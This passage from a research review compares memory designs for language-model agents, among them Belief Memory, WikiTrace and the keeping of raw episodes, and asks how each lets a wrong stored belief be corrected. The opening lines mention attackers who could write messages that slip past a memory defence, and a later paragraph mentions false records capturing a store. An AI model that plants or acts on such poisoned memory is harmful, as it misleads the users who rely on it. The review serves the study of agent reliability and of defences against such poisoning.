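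Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, and the attackers in their tests didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could write messages that pass the checks.

### Keeping rival conclusions

Liao and colleagues built Belief Memory to keep rival conclusions side by side. The system gives each new conclusion a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. Evidence for a rival conclusion lowers this confidence to 0.25, but the system also keeps the earlier version. A language model estimates these figures, and Liao and colleagues don't treat them as accurate probabilities.

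They tested which part of the design mattered by removing one part at a time.

| Version | Household tasks completed | Answers about conversations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest conclusion stored | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| All conclusions stored, confidence hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Full system | 59.9% | 42.4 |

Most of the improvement on the household tasks came from keeping the alternatives, while on the questions about conversations it came mostly from showing the agent how confident to be in each one. A system that stored all the alternatives but removed the confidence figures at retrieval would therefore keep only part of the benefit.

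Liao and colleagues also tested correction directly. They selected 102 wrong entries that ranked high in searches while the right conclusion didn't appear in the results. The system then received ten updates, each either evidence for the right conclusion or a misleading observation. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stored only one conclusion, and it took an average of 4.75 updates to do so.

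This shows that evidence can change which conclusion the search ranks higher, but not that the agent would act on the right conclusion. A reader that receives both conclusions can still use the wrong one, as Murshed found with outdated facts.

The rule for rival conclusions also gives the latest evidence so much weight that one repeated mistake can reverse a correction. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a confidence of 0.8 that Arden failed its audit, and the colleague's message lowers it to 0.25. If the assistant then misreads the digest again and rates that evidence at 0.7, that confidence rises to 1 − (0.75 × 0.3), or about 0.78, and its confidence that Arden passed falls to 0.25.

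It is also unclear whether Belief Memory would prevent capture. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether confidence in a false conclusion would rise as false observations accumulate, much as false records take over an ordinary store.

### Linking lessons to the runs behind them

WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, takes up to three lessons from each past task and links them to a summary and the full record. It gives the agent every lesson at the start of a new task. It also instructs the agent to open the full record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails.

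Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The researchers also counted how often agents failed tasks that they usually solved without memory. This rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace, compared with 9.7% when the agent was rerun without memory. Many such failures are therefore due to chance rather than bad lessons.

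A language model examined 355 cases from five memory designs to find failures that memory had caused. In each case, the agent had failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. The model traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed, and 20% to a wrong lesson. Lessons that were wrong or didn't apply to the task accounted for 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

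The original records probably explain only part of the improvement, because WikiTrace also did better than lessons alone in runs where the agent never opened one. In those runs, agents reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instructions may have made them more selective. When agents did open a record, they changed their plan 43% of the time and revised a lesson 24% of the time.

In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that worked. The agent opened the record of a successful attempt, saw the procedure working and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the incorrect lesson and failed.

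However, WikiTrace's memory didn't change during the tests, so although the agent set the wrong lesson aside for one task, the next agent would receive it again. If "Avoid Arden" linked to the digest, the assistant could discover that Alder was the firm that failed. But avoiding Arden wouldn't make any action fail, so the assistant might have no reason to follow the link until the colleague's message contradicted the advice.

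Each task cost 1.17 times as much as with lessons alone, a modest increase. A larger memory would be harder to manage because the prompt grows with every lesson.

### Keeping episodes instead of rewriting summaries

Repeatedly rewriting a memory can make it worse even when all the inputs are correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

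In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy also fell, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. Newer models also did worse when they managed their own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
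| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The models grouped tasks that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew lessons that were too specific when the examples were too similar. The second cause is especially relevant to corrections. If the assistant shortens "Avoid Arden until it passes an audit" to "Avoid Arden", a later report that Arden passed its audit no longer bears directly on the advice.

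The alternative to summarising is to keep the original episodes. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or summarise episodes, the agents mostly kept them. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise after every round. Agents that could only keep or delete episodes did about as well as those that could also summarise.

In that comparison, the agents that had to summarise also lost the original episodes after each round, so some of the harm may have come from losing them rather than from writing the summaries. If so, an agent could write summaries safely as long as it also kept the episodes.

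Raw episodes also did well on other tasks. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks across several apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with all the raw episodes, and 65% to 68% with three methods that turned the episodes into lessons. One of those methods reached 76% when it also had the right answers.

The puzzle experiments used correct solutions, while most of the health-record agent's stored answers were wrong. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the early finding that adding every record made agents worse. Keeping episodes protects good evidence from bad rewriting, but it also preserves bad episodes, so results still need checking. The raw history also eventually becomes too long to read in full. Anti-Persistence, the design that discards its advice after each task, handles this by retrieving only similar records.

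### Which designs have been tested with a correction?

Keeping the evidence makes a correction possible, but the correction still needs to be tested. For each design, the table shows what remains available for a later correction and the closest test of such a correction.

| Design | What remains for a later correction | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Storing results that pass a check | Records of the accepted tasks | Deleting records that led to poor results |
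| Requiring agreement with the store | Existing records, but the rule keeps out a dissenting correction | New answers judged against a mostly false store |
| A-MAC | A merged entry | None |
| AM-Sentry | The entries it admitted | Changed deadlines and other details, scored together with unchanged facts |
| Belief Memory | Rival conclusions and earlier versions | Evidence against 102 wrong entries, judged by search ranking |
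| WikiTrace | The full record behind each lesson | Agents revising wrong lessons during a task |
| Keeping episodes | The original records | None |

Only Belief Memory started with wrong entries in the store, supplied evidence against them and measured whether the store changed. But its test mixed true evidence with misleading observations, and no user said plainly that an entry was false. CUPMEM was tested on later advice as well as recall, but the test used facts that had changed rather than claims that had always been false.

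None of these studies includes all three conditions needed to calculate residual influence. The capture experiments come closest to having an error-free baseline because some of their stores started with mostly true records, but those stores still contained a false record.

WikiTrace keeps the evidence that would expose a mistake but leaves the wrong lesson in place for the next task, while A-MAC can replace the wrong entry but doesn't require a link to the evidence behind it. A system could combine the two by keeping the original record and marking the lesson invalid once the agent finds the mistake. The purchasing assistant would then need to reread the digest only once, as long as later searches took the mark into account.
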